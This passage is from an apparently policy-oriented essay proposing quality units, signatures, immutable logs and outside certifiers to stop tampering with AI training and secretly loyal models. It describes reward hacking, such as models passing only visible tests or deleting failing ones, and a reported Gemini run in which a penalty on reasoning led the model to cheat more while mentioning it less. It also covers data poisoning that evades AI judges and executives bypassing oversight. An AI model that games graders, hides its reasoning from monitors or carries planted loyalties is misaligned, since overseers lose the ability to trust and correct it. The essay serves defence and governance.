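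| Production record: code, configuration, logs | The plan before the run, and the logs during and after it | That the run followed the plan, and that someone has explained every difference | The plan, and the report on each deviation | to let the run start, or to accept an unexplained change |
| Half-finished material: checkpoints | The weights at points fixed in advance, with test results | The model's behaviour against written limits | Permission to continue from that checkpoint | to let later training build on it |
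| Release: deployment | The final weights, the whole record and the audit results | That the weights going into use are the ones the unit tested | A release for one stated use | to allow that use, or a wider one |

A hash is a short string of characters that a computer calculates from a file. Changing one letter of the file changes the hash, and with a sound method nobody can construct a different file with the same hash. If a supplier sends the hash separately, the unit can confirm that the dataset it received is the one the supplier sent. This check is weaker than the identity test on a drum of ingredient, because a matching hash shows only that the file is unaltered. The hash will still match if someone at the supplier planted bad examples before calculating it.

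The unit should review reward models and training environments as carefully as text. A reward model scores another model's answers. A training environment is a simulated workplace, such as a computer with a broken program to repair, together with software that grades the work. If a grader gives full marks when the model deletes a failing test, the model will learn to delete tests, so the unit should try to cheat each grader before releasing it. The unit would also need a record of how the company made each reward model's training data.

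In reinforcement learning, the model produces much of its training material during the run by attempting tasks, a situation with no close equivalent in tablet manufacturing. The unit can approve the tasks and the grader in advance, but it can only sample the attempts afterwards.

The production record is easier to keep for a model than for a drug, because computers can log every setting, file and command automatically. But the people who run the computers may be able to edit the logs, an ability that an Intas employee tried to arrange with a software supplier. The logs should therefore go straight to storage that the training team cannot alter. The unit could also compare expected and actual quantities, as drug makers do with yield. If the approved datasets contain 5 million examples and the run should use each once, but the logs show 5.01 million, then 10,000 examples came from somewhere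 else.

A long training run may save hundreds of checkpoints, more than the unit could audit. It would have to choose a few, probably at the end of pretraining, between the main stages of post-training, and at the end of training. One sensible place is after supervised fine-tuning, in which the model learns from examples of good answers. *SFT Drives Gemini's Safety Properties* identifies this stage as one where interventions can have a large effect on the safety and behaviour of Google's Gemini models. That may not be true of models that other companies train differently.

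Holding a checkpoint is expensive if the chips sit idle. With 10,000 chips that cost $2 an hour each, a two-day wait costs nearly $1 million. The company could instead continue training while the unit does its tests, and discard the later work if the checkpoint fails. This is cheaper if the checkpoint passes, but each day the unit takes to decide makes a rejection more expensive and increases the pressure to approve.

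### Internal use before release

A checkpoint can do harm as soon as somebody runs it with access to other computers, as the break-in at Hugging Face showed. Somebody should therefore approve even safety tests. Quarantining a checkpoint would mean that only a few listed machines can load it and that those machines have no internet access.

The unit would then have to approve internal uses separately, because their risks differ greatly. An employee who asks the model to explain an error message will read the answer before acting on it. An agent that edits the company's code overnight may make thousands of changes that nobody reads closely. The riskiest use is probably work on the model's successor. If a model with a secret loyalty writes the next model's training examples, or screens the dataset for poison, it could pass the loyalty on without further help from the insider who planted it.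 For the same reason, the unit should not let a model review the data for that model's own training run.

Drug makers keep distribution records so that they can recall a bad batch. An AI company would need a similar record for each checkpoint it uses internally, listing the code the checkpoint wrote, the data it labelled and the decisions it influenced. Without that record, the company could delete a bad checkpoint but leave its outputs in use.

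A veto would be most unpopular here. Staff want the newest model because it makes them faster, and a company that waits two weeks may worry that its competitors won't wait.

### An illustration: one post-training run

Imagine a company that is post-training a coding model. The run and all its numbers are hypothetical.

A contractor sends 40,000 example conversations in which an expert repairs a program. The company's training software loads only files whose hashes are on the quality unit's approved list, so the dataset is quarantined on arrival. The unit calculates the file's hash, which differs from the one the contractor sent separately. The file contains 40,180 conversations. An engineer on the training team explains that she added 180 to improve the model's work with databases and didn't think the change was worth mentioning.

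The unit gets a fresh copy from the contractor, and this time the hash matches. It registers the 180 additions as a separate dataset under the engineer's name. At a minute each, one person would need about 17 weeks to read all 40,000 conversations, so an AI reviewer picks out the 2,000 most unusual, and people read those along with all the additions. Two of the additions show a program writing a database password into a log file that anyone can open. The engineer had copied both from an old project. The unit rejects those two and releases everything else for this run.

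After the model has trained on these examples, reinforcement learning begins. The signed plan allows 24 days, with a checkpoint every night and a review on days 12 and 24. On day 9 a server fails, and the engineer on call switches to an older version of the grader to keep the run going. The configuration no longer matches the plan, so the software opens a deviation. The unit lets the run continue because the engineer's decision may have been reasonable, but it puts a hold on every checkpoint saved after the switch.

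The investigation finds that the older grader used only tests the model could see, so the model could earn full marks with code that handled only those tests. The unit compares two checkpoints on tasks with hidden tests, where the plan set a limit of cheating on 4% of tasks. The day 8 checkpoint cheats on 2% and the day 12 checkpoint on 9%. The unit rejects the day 12 checkpoint and the others saved since the switch.

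The training team proposes to continue training with the correct grader, which should teach the model to stop. The quality unit refuses because the model might learn to stop only where the grader can detect the behavior. The team restarts from day 8 and loses four days.

The final checkpoint cheats on 3% of test tasks. With 500 tasks, the margin of error would be about 1.5 percentage points each way, and the true rate could easily be above the limit. The plan called for 2,000, which gives a margin of about 0.75 points, so the model passes. The unit chose this number in advance, which matters because a team that adds tasks until the result looks good is testing into compliance, as Barr did.

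An audit finds no sign of a secret loyalty, though this is weak evidence that there isn't one. The unit confirms that the weights on the company's servers have the same hash as the weights it tested, so that nobody can substitute another model. It then signs a release for staff to use the model as a coding assistant. It does not allow the model to work on its successor's training data, and it postpones the decision on public release until a second group has audited the model.

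The procedure works in this example because the engineers are honest and hidden tests can measure this kind of cheating. A malicious engineer would have tried to get the 180 conversations into the contractor's original file and made them look much more ordinary than a password in a log.

### Google's misplaced penalty

A quality unit would call an error in one of Google's training runs a deviation. Recent models write out their reasoning before they answer, and developers monitor this text for signs of misbehaviour. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a run in which a penalty for taking shortcuts was accidentally applied to the model's written reasoning. Google avoids such penalties because a model may stop mentioning its shortcuts but keep taking them.

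Figures from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), suggest that the model cheated more but mentioned it less as training went on. Words associated with cheating became 61% less frequent in its reasoning, while features of its solutions that suggest cheating became 26% more common. The share of shortcuts it left unmentioned rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

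Suppose that actual cheating also rose by 26%. For every 100 shortcuts at the start, 11 of them silent, there would be 126 at the end, 46 of them silent, so silent cheating would have roughly quadrupled. Yet anybody who monitored the run by searching for suspicious words would have seen a large improvement.

The run was small, and Google did not use it for any production model. But suppose a company found the same mistake in a model it planned to release next week. As in a drug maker's investigation, the first step would be to establish how far the mistake had spread. Other runs may have used the same code, and other models may have learned from this one's answers. The unit would also need to know exactly when the penalty began so that it could find the last checkpoint saved before then.

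Google has decent evidence that the penalty made the model mention cheating less, because mentions stayed roughly constant in a comparable run without the penalty. The size of the effect is less clear. By the rough calculation above, shortcuts that the model openly mentioned fell only from 89 to 80, much less than the 61% fall in suspicious words. Perhaps the model still mentioned many shortcuts but in blander language, or perhaps the two measures cover different things. An investigator could settle this by giving the model tasks where hidden tests detect cheating regardless of what it writes, then reading what it wrote each time it cheated.

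The investigator should also ask whether the change was an accident. Google says it was, and there is no reason to doubt that. But the same change would greatly help someone trying to give a model a secret loyalty, because it trains the model to keep incriminating thoughts out of its reasoning. It could also be as small as one line of configuration. The unit would want to know who made the change, who reviewed it, and whether the person who made it had made others.

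If the company's safety case relies on people or software reading the model's reasoning, the unit should probably reject every checkpoint saved after the penalty began. More training without the penalty might restore the model's openness, but the comparison run doesn't show that, because the model in that run had not learned to hide anything.

### No specification for goals

AI companies publish principles for how their models should behave, but nobody can measure honesty or loyalty to users the way a laboratory measures a tablet's strength. Public targets are also scarce, and Cheng noticed that Anthropic's roadmap of high-priority safety goals had no goal for alignment, the match between a model's goals and its developer's intentions.

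The unit could set limits on narrower things, such as the rate of cheating on hidden tests. A model could stay within all of these limits and still have bad goals, just as the contaminated heparin passed the clotting test. Some important properties also have no test when a model is released. According to Cheng, nobody knew at release that Gemini 3.1 Pro was unusually good at controlling what it writes in its reasoning, because the benchmark that measures this did not exist yet. Because such tests may come later and weights do not expire, an AI company should keep the weights of every model it releases, as drug makers keep reserve samples, and run new tests on them.

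The missing specification is a serious problem for certifying that a model has good goals, but a less serious one for catching tampering. A drug maker's quality unit can hold back a batch over an unexplained discrepancy, and a unit for models could apply the same rule. To tamper with a model, an insider has to change the data, code, rewards or weights, and the unit can compare all of these with the signed plan. For example, the unit could reject a checkpoint trained on 10,000 examples of unknown origin without needing a theory of good goals.

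This rule does not help if the plan itself contains harmful material that looks harmless. The unit would then depend on its review to catch the material, and review, like testing, can miss something that someone has disguised.

### Runs that happen once

Drug makers validate a process by repeating it. An AI company may do only a few very large training runs a year, and it usually changes the data, the code and the size of the model between them, so its earlier successful runs do not validate the next one.

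Small runs can partly fill the gap. Google's small run showed how the misplaced penalty changed the model's reasoning, and a company can afford to repeat such an experiment many times. But the company still has to guess whether a training change would affect a much larger model in the same way or to the same degree.

The company can also validate the steps it repeats every week, such as screening datasets, copying checkpoints and loading weights onto servers. The unit could slip 100 harmless but suspicious-looking examples into incoming datasets and count how many the reviewers find. If they find 60, the company can estimate that its screening catches 60% of examples of that kind, give or take about ten points. An insider's examples would probably be harder to find, so 60% is best read as an upper limit.

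### What drug regulators allow AI to do

No team of people can read a billion documents, so AI would do most of the reading. Drug regulators have begun to decide how far a quality unit may rely on AI, and they have been cautious.

In April 2026, FDA sent a warning letter to a small maker of homeopathic drugs in Michigan. The letter, *Purolea Cosmetics Lab* (2026), describes how the company used AI agents to write its specifications, procedures and master production records. Nobody had properly reviewed the documents. FDA treated this as a violation of section 211.22(c), which requires the quality unit to approve such documents. The company had also sold drugs without validating its process. When investigators pointed this out, it replied that it hadn't known about the requirement because the AI agent "never told" it.

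This was the first time FDA had cited a company for relying improperly on AI in its GMP duties, according to DLA Piper's *FDA warning letter highlights risks of using AI in drug manufacturing* (2026). NutraIngredients' *FDA warning letter surrounding herpes products underscores potential misuse of AI* (2026) counts the letter as the fourth to mention AI. Investigators also saw insects and filth in the factory, and the company released products without testing them for microbes. A firm this careless might have ended up with similarly poor procedures without AI, for example by copying them from a website.

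FDA did not forbid the use of AI, but if the company resumes production, an authorised human in its quality unit must review and clear any output or recommendation from an AI agent that helps with GMP work. That is reasonable for a few dozen procedures. An AI reviewer that screens a billion documents produces a billion outputs, and having a person clear each one would save little work over having people read the documents. An AI company would have to apply the rule to the screening procedure and to the documents that the AI flags, and accept that no human will see most of the rest.

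The European Union is working on more detailed rules in Annex 22, a planned addition to its guide to good manufacturing practice. The 2025 draft covers critical uses of AI, meaning those that directly affect patient safety, product quality or data integrity. It allows models that always give the same output for the same input and do not change during use. According to EMA's *Good manufacturing practice*, a notice for an expert workshop in the summer of 2026, the draft indicated that generative AI and large language models should not be used for critical uses.

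EMA (2026) reported in February that the draft had attracted about 1,300 comments, and many of them favoured a softer approach. According to an interview in Cell & Gene (2026), the drafters' main task is to decide whether the rule should depend on a model's effect on the product instead of the type of model. At the workshop, EMA asked experts how reliably automatic safeguards can stop a model from inventing data, and whether some decisions are too critical to leave to a model under any combination of safeguards and human oversight. The annex was still a draft in early November, and EMA's *Final Minutes* (2026) of a June meeting give early 2027 as its expected publication date.

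Applied literally, the 2025 draft would stop an AI company from using a language model to screen training data, since that is surely a critical use. The company would then have to leave nearly all of the data unread, which is worse. But the draft's conditions for the models it does allow would suit data review quite well. A company must show that the model performs at least as well as the process it replaces, so it must first measure how well its human reviewers do. The model can mark a case as "undecided" and pass it to a person. If the company tests the model less because a human makes the final decision, it must monitor how consistently that human performs.

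Checking an AI's decisions one at a time may not be enough. In Pharmaceutical Online's *What Europe's Draft Annex 22 Actually Asks Of Human Oversight Of AI*, the consultant Sachin Bhandari describes a drug maker that used AI to rate the seriousness of deviations. The quality team approved every rating, and each one looked plausible. When Bhandari and the client compared several months of ratings by site, they found that one packaging site had never received a high rating, though some of its deviations should have. The model had been trained on data from a factory that made sterile products, and it rated events low or medium when it didn't find words such as "sterile".

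A unit that screens training data could make the same comparison between suppliers. If the AI reviewer flags one document in 10,000 from most contractors but none of the 5 million from another, that contractor may be unusually careful, or the reviewer may be failing to detect problems in that contractor's documents. The unit should have people read a sample from that contractor before it releases anything more. It should also treat the reviewer as part of the controlled process, with a hash and a signed record of changes, because an insider who can retrain the reviewer doesn't need to disguise the data.

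## How could a veto inside an AI company withstand pressure from the top?

A company can prevent anyone, including its chief executive, from secretly bypassing the quality unit, but it cannot protect the unit from a chief executive who is willing to dismantle it openly, because whoever set the unit up can usually abolish it. The realistic aim is to ensure that an override requires the cooperation of several people who do not answer to one another and leaves evidence outside the company. Only a law can go further, by adding penalties and rights of access that the company cannot cancel.

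### The chief executive as the insider

In *How much should we worry about secretly loyal AIs* (2026), Banerjee is most worried about company leaders and state actors. Senior executives and technical leads can get around security controls, reach the training systems directly, and use versions of a model that help with any request. Banerjee also expects their jobs to be among the last that AI takes over, so they may remain after the engineers who might have objected have gone.

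Someone who wanted to plant a secret loyalty today would probably need skilled colleagues, any of whom might refuse or report it. Banerjee expects attackers to wait until they can have an AI system do the research instead. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025), a report by Apollo Research, applies similar reasoning to governments. A traditional coup takes many conspirators, but a small group with very capable AI might manage without them. Lamerton and Roger note that Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, who also wrote about AI-enabled coups in 2025, identified hard-to-detect secret loyalties as a risk factor.

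A chief executive might not think of any of this as sabotage. Companies openly decide how their models discuss politics, much as news networks set editorial policy, and Banerjee and Aarne think the line between editorial standards and enforced loyalty is already blurred. *AIs with Secret Loyalties are a Serious but Addressable Threat* mentions a deployed frontier model that systematically consulted one individual's views before answering some politically sensitive questions. That doesn't prove anyone trained the model to do so, but a quality unit would need a rule for such cases.

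Requiring disclosure is probably the most workable rule. The unit would have no say over the company's published principles, but it would reject any data or reward signal that favours a particular person or organisation unless those principles explicitly allow it. The chief executive could still make a controversial decision about the model, but would have to disclose it.

### Software that refuses unsigned files

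Executives can most easily defeat a quality unit by not consulting it, as Emergent's did when they took on contracts over which the unit had no say. An AI company can make its unit harder to bypass by using cryptographic signatures. The unit holds a secret key and uses it to sign the hash of each dataset or checkpoint it approves. The training software has a matching public key that can check signatures but not create them. If someone changes a file after approval, the check fails and the software doesn't load it. The servers that run finished models can do the same check.

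A single keyholder is easy to pressure, so the company could issue five keys and require any three to release a model. If each keyholder has a 10% chance of giving way under pressure, and they decide independently, the chance that at least three give way is about 0.9%. But they won't decide independently if they all have the same boss, and a chief executive who can replace three of them can appoint people who will approve the release.

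Banerjee and Aarne recommend much of this. They want more than one person to authorise any change to a dataset and any deployment of a model. They also want regular checks that the model in use has the same hash as the approved one, ideally through a channel built into the hardware. The research organisation RAND also recommends limiting who can start or modify training.

Signatures are much less useful during a training run because the weights change constantly, so there is no fixed hash to compare them with. Someone who controls the run could alter the weights between two checkpoints, and the unit would see only an approved dataset and a new checkpoint. One remedy is to repeat part of the run from the earlier checkpoint, using the logged data and settings, and check whether it produces the same weights. Training runs don't normally repeat exactly, and Banerjee and Aarne call for research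 on making them do so. They also warn that storing everything an auditor might want from every step would probably overwhelm the company's storage.

If exact repeats become practical, the unit should always repeat the last few segments of a training run and choose the others at random. If somebody has tampered with one of 100 segments, repeating ten at random gives the unit only a 10% chance of picking that one. But Banerjee argues that an attack is most likely to succeed at the end of training, because there is no later training to wear the loyalty away. The unit would have to do this again after each update, since companies keep training their models after release.

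Server administrators could still install software that skips these checks, and an executive could order them to. An executive could also train a model on rented computers that the unit doesn't know about. The company can make both harder by putting the checking software under a separate team and showing the unit every computing bill.

A valid signature, like a matching hash, doesn't mean the data are clean. Banerjee and Aarne describe an attack called Phantom Transfer, in which an AI judge failed to filter out the poisoned examples even when told exactly how the attack worked. An insider who can disguise data this well doesn't need to bypass the unit to get the data approved.

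### Overrides in writing

A quality unit will sometimes be wrong, and its mistakes could be serious. It might hold back an update that fixes a dangerous security hole because one test gave an odd result. If the company has no procedure for such a case, somebody will improvise one.

The unit could have a true veto over unexplained changes and a power to delay everything else. If a hash doesn't match or nobody can explain where 10,000 examples came from, nobody should be able to override the unit's refusal, because the company can correct the problem. If the dispute is over how to interpret a test, the chief executive could ask the board to override the unit. The request would be in writing, with the unit's objections attached, and an outside body would receive a copy before the override took effect.

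This arrangement relies on the board understanding what it reads. In *Frontier AI developers need an internal audit function*, Schuett (2023) points out that outside directors work part-time and depend for information on executives, who may tell them what they want to hear. He recommends an internal audit team that is independent of senior management and reports directly to the board. The head of that team would tell the board how far to trust the head of risk's assessment of how dangerous a model is.

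Schuett's proposal builds on the Three Lines Model, a common way of dividing responsibility for risk, which he had already applied to AI in *Three lines of defense against risks from AI* (2022). The teams that make the product are responsible for its risks. Specialists in areas such as security and compliance help those teams and challenge them. Internal audit stays out of daily operations and checks both groups. A quality unit that approves datasets every day would belong with the specialists, so internal audit would need to check it too. The auditors would have no veto, but they could tell the board if the unit had stopped using its own.

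*How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (Gomez, Buick and colleagues, 2025) includes release gates and override controls among the things to audit. Such an audit is fairly cheap because it is mostly interviews and reading documents, but it can miss what happens in practice. The paper gives the example of Equifax, a credit bureau that had risk registers and written procedures but left known security holes open, which attackers exploited in 2017. An auditor of a quality unit should therefore also try to start a training run with an unsigned dataset and see whether the software stops it.

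An annual audit would be too slow to catch most overrides. Gomez and colleagues put the interval between major model releases at roughly 110 days, so a company might release three models between audits. They suggest extra reviews of six to eight weeks after unexpected events, such as a deployment without the required safety sign-off. A company could make every override trigger such a review automatically.

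A chief executive can still defeat a written override procedure if the board is loyal or easily intimidated. The outside body would know about the override, but without legal power to intervene, it could only object or make the override public.

### Budget, staff and tenure

A chief executive can weaken the unit without confronting it by leaving it understaffed. If 400 datasets arrive each month and each needs five hours of review, the unit has 2,000 hours of work, enough for about 13 full-time reviewers. If the company freezes hiring at seven, the unit must either leave nearly half of the datasets waiting or spend about half as long on each.

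Quarantine helps protect the unit's budget because unreviewed datasets stay locked. A company that underfunds the unit will slow its own training, which gives the chief executive a reason to pay for reviewers. But the unit might give in to the pressure and do quicker reviews, which outsiders wouldn't notice. Its procedures should therefore set a minimum amount of work for each type of review, and the board should see the backlog and the average time spent per review.

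The board could approve the unit's budget for several years at a time and tie it to the company's spending on training, so that the unit grows with its work. The head of the unit could serve a fixed term and be removable only by the board, for stated reasons. The company could also promise to tell an outside body at once if the head leaves early, as European drug makers must tell the authorities when they unexpectedly replace a Qualified Person. It would also need to consider how it pays reviewers, because those who hold a lot of company shares could lose money if a refusal delays a big launch.

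None of this prevents subtler pressure. Reviewers need computing time to test checkpoints, and the training team may control the queue. A reviewer who hopes to join the training team next year may also not want to reject its work this year. The board could guarantee the computing time, but it can't do much about reviewers' career ambitions.

### A second certifier

Protecting the head of a unit from dismissal would not help if that person were dishonest, as at Akorn, and could make them harder to remove. A second certifier outside the company, with its own key, would guard against this because a release would need both signatures.

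Gomez and colleagues compare three ways to staff an internal audit team, and the same choices apply here. Employees know the systems and can work with sensitive material securely, but outsiders may feel that the company is judging its own work. An outside firm looks more independent, but it knows less about how the company works and has a conflict of interest if it also sells the company advice. Gomez and colleagues favour a mixture, in which a head of audit inside the company brings in outside specialists and can keep the most secret material in-house.

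That compromise works better for finding mistakes than for finding a corrupt insider. Gomez and colleagues cite one example of the compromise, METR's review of an Anthropic report on sabotage risk. METR relied mainly on the company's answers to detailed questions and did not inspect most of the sensitive evidence. Such a review could easily miss tampering with the model if the person who did it also answers the questions.

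The second certifier would therefore need to see the training data and the weights. Dillingham, Pimpale and Bowman describe an experiment in which researchers planted a hidden goal in a model and several teams of auditors looked for it. Every team that found it had access to the weights and training data, while the team that could only ask the model questions failed.

One of Banerjee's two suggestions for making the search easier is to list everyone a secret loyalty might plausibly serve and test the model for loyalty to each. Banerjee estimates that the list would have about 25 high-priority people, such as senior officials and heads of AI companies, or 500 to 2,000 if it included every insider with access to training. That is a short list for an automated test. However, in Lamerton and Roger's experiments, auditors who could only query the model did better after learning whom it served,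 but their success rate was still low.

The other is to have models from different companies check one another's work. An attacker who has corrupted one company's model probably hasn't corrupted its competitors' models, so those may flag the odd answers. Forethought similarly advises governments to buy AI from several companies and to get their testing tools from someone other than the maker of the system being tested. Cross-checking stops working if one company gets far ahead, because its competitors' models may not be able to understand what its model is doing. Banerjee thinks it more likely than not that one company will get that far ahead.

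A company that chooses and pays its certifier can choose a lenient one, or end the contract after an unwelcome finding. A foreign intelligence service might also recruit someone in each organisation, though that is much harder than recruiting one person. Regularly changing the certifier's staff would probably help too, given what Ball and his colleagues found about inspectors who repeatedly visited the same factory.

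### Logs that the training team cannot edit

Banerjee and Aarne want companies to record every change to a dataset, including filtering, in storage that nobody can alter afterwards. RAND makes a similar recommendation for logs. A company can also make changes to a log detectable without special storage, by including in each entry the hash of the entry before it and sending the latest hash to an outside body every evening. If someone later changes an entry, every hash after it will change and no longer match the outside body's copies. The outside body never has to see the log, so the company gives away no secrets.

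This protects entries after somebody has written them, but it doesn't stop people from writing false entries or leaving actions out. At Intas, analysts left out some weighings, so even a perfect archive would have preserved an incomplete record. Automatic logging helps, but the people who maintain the logging software could tamper with it, so changes to the software would also need the unit's signature.

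Banerjee proposes monitoring the messages that employees send to AI systems that do research especially closely. An attacker who uses such a system to plant a loyalty has to instruct it in fairly plain language. Reading those messages should be much easier than working out whether a very capable AI is hiding something in its code.

The logs would have to include the chief executive's messages. Forethought recommends that nobody, including executives, get access to training on trust alone. An executive may have a good reason for an exception, such as confidential merger talks, but the exception may become permanent. An attacker could also run a private copy of the model on a machine that keeps no logs. The unit's record of where each checkpoint is running would then matter more than the chat logs.

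### What if the chief executive withdraws the veto?

Each of these safeguards can look strong on its own even if one person can switch off all of them. Some governments divide military power between rival forces to make a coup harder. *Compute-Sovereignty Capture* (2026) discusses this form of civilian control and argues that dividing control of AI systems helps only if no single coalition can disable every route to recovery.

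In an AI company, a route to recovery might be the unit's signature, the outside certifier or the log archive. Each route has a list of people who could disable it alone, and a group that includes at least one person from every list can disable all the routes. Mathematicians call such a group a hitting set. If the chief executive can replace the head of the unit, end the certifier's contract and give orders to whoever runs the archive, the smallest hitting set is one person. Adding a fourth safeguard that the chief executive also controls doesn't change that. Moving the log archive to an organisation that the chief executive can't instruct raises the minimum to two people, and is probably more useful than adding several committees.

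Even a board with full authority over a chief executive may be unable to enforce its decisions. In November 2023, OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman. Its members reportedly felt that he had withheld important information and lied to them. After criticism inside the company and a public outcry, Altman returned and board members had to resign. Schuett cautions that many details are not public and that it is hard to say what an internal audit team would have changed. Better evidence might have helped the board explain its decision. But a quality unit has less authority than a board, so it would be in an even weaker position if it defied a chief executive who had the support of most of the staff and the investors.

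The objection that a chief executive can withdraw a veto that a chief executive granted is largely correct. The best reply is that people would notice the withdrawal. An executive who wants to plant a secret loyalty needs secrecy, and abolishing the quality unit a month before a big training run would invite scrutiny. Banerjee similarly aims only to make an attack difficult enough, and the consequences of discovery bad enough, that a rational person won't try. Deterrence offers less protection against a leader who no longer fears the consequences.

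### Delay, scarce reviewers and a new target

A company racing its competitors may also decide that the delay is too long. If it releases a major model every 110 days and the unit takes two weeks to certify each one, certification uses about 13% of the cycle. Banerjee and Aarne accept that many of their security measures would slow developers down enough to discourage adoption, and they want research into making the measures less of a nuisance.

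Schuett replies that delay can be in a company's own interest. OpenAI spent six months on safety work before it released GPT-4, and he thinks an internal audit team might have added weeks or months by finding flaws in that work. But he also notes that Alphabet lost roughly $100 billion in market value after its chatbot Bard made mistakes in a public demonstration. The example shows that haste can be expensive, but those were ordinary errors that anybody could see. A secret loyalty might never embarrass the company, so fear of embarrassment gives it little reason to look for one. A better reply is that most of the unit's work can be done during training without delaying anybody. The final audit is harder to fit in, and a company that does it thoroughly will sometimes lose to a competitor that doesn't.

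Finding reviewers is also difficult. Few people understand both auditing and frontier AI, and many of those who do work on the teams they would have to review. *A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* (2025) warns that risk management can quickly become "purely performative" without independent checks, but it also warns that internal auditors may lack technical expertise. Schuett suggests training auditors in AI and AI specialists in auditing. Gomez and colleagues suggest a cooling-off period so that nobody audits controls they recently helped design. A company could start with outside reviewers while it trains its own. The British bank Monzo did this with internal audit, moving from a fully outsourced team to a largely in-house one between 2018 and 2024.

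The veto may affect whom a chief executive chooses for the job. A chief executive may want the most perceptive person available as an adviser, but may prefer someone unlikely to use the veto for a role that can stop a launch. A perceptive adviser who has to persuade people could then do more good than a less perceptive official with a veto. This is a good reason for the board to make the appointment, and for the company to keep some independent advisers without a veto.

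Finally, the unit would be an obvious target for spies because it would know how the company screens its data, which is what an attacker most wants to learn. Banerjee and Aarne suggest splitting the filters between teams so that no insider understands the whole system. They acknowledge that this makes the work slower and perhaps worse, and that it concentrates power in the few people who see everything.

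A unit that can refuse data but cannot edit datasets or weights has little power to insert a loyalty into a model. A corrupt reviewer could approve a colleague's poisoned data, but without the unit that data would have gone in anyway. Refusals can still shape a model, however. If a reviewer rejected every document that criticised a certain politician and approved the flattering ones, the model would learn a one-sided view. The unit should therefore record a reason for each rejection, and its auditors should compare rejection rates between topics and sources.

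### What needs a law

A company could adopt nearly all of these measures next month and drop them the month after. A law would matter most for the measures that have to stay in place even if the company changes its mind.

| Safeguard | What a company can do by itself | What only a law can add |
|---|---|---|
| Signatures | Build the checks into its training software and servers | An offence of using an unapproved model, even if the model turns out to be harmless |
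| Written overrides | Require the board's approval and tell an outside body | Personal liability for executives, and a regulator who can stop the override |
| Budget and tenure | Fixed terms, and a budget that the board sets | A duty to report dismissals to a regulator, and a remedy for reviewers who lose their jobs for refusing |
| Second certifier | Sign a contract with one | Access that the company cannot end |
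| Logs | Send hashes to an outside archive | Criminal penalties for destroying or falsifying records |

The offence in the first row would copy the American rule on adulterated drugs. Prosecutors would need to prove only that the company used a model without the required approval, not that the model has a secret loyalty, which may be impossible to prove.

Most existing proposals don't go this far. Schuett argues that society shouldn't rely on companies to set up internal audit voluntarily, and that regulation will eventually be necessary and might require it, as it does in other industries. The EU's code of practice requires signatories to report the results of their risk-management checks to the board but, as Gomez and colleagues explain, lets them decide who does the checks and how. Banerjee and Aarne recommend that the US government organise simulated attacks on AI companies, write voluntary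 security standards, set up a centre for sharing information about threats, and fund research. None of these steps would restrain a chief executive who didn't want to cooperate, though they would help a willing company.

### Government certifiers

A law depends on officials to enforce it, and they may have their own reasons to want a loyal model. Dillingham and colleagues, writing for the Foundation for American Innovation (FAI), a think tank, point out that the American agencies that could look for secret loyalties all belong to the executive branch. Those agencies have strong reason to find a model that secretly favours its developer or a foreign state, but much less reason to find one that favours the president or another senior official.

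The executive branch also has a lot of influence over AI companies. In 2025 the Pentagon signed agreements with four of them, each worth up to $200 million. Other departments control export licences for chips and can bring antitrust cases. A company that wants a contract may guess what would please the government and train its model accordingly, without being asked.

Dillingham and colleagues want Congress to set up its own technical team, perhaps by reviving the Office of Technology Assessment, which used to advise it on science. FAI's *Secret Loyalties in Government AI*, another version of their argument, suggests the Government Accountability Office, which answers to Congress. Either would be more independent of the president, but members of Congress have political interests too, and the same party often controls both Congress and the presidency.

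FAI also warns that the access a government needs to check a model could let it shape the model. A partial answer, based on the quality unit, is to let a government certifier read the data and weights but not change them. The certifier could refuse approval only on narrow grounds, such as a missing signature or data of unknown origin, and could not reject a model for the opinions it expresses. This would leave officials less room to demand favours, though they could still threaten a company's contracts.

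FAI thinks companies might welcome outside evaluators, because a company could then warn an official who wanted a hidden loyalty built into its model that somebody would discover it. That warning would be partly a bluff unless the evaluators could also read the training data.
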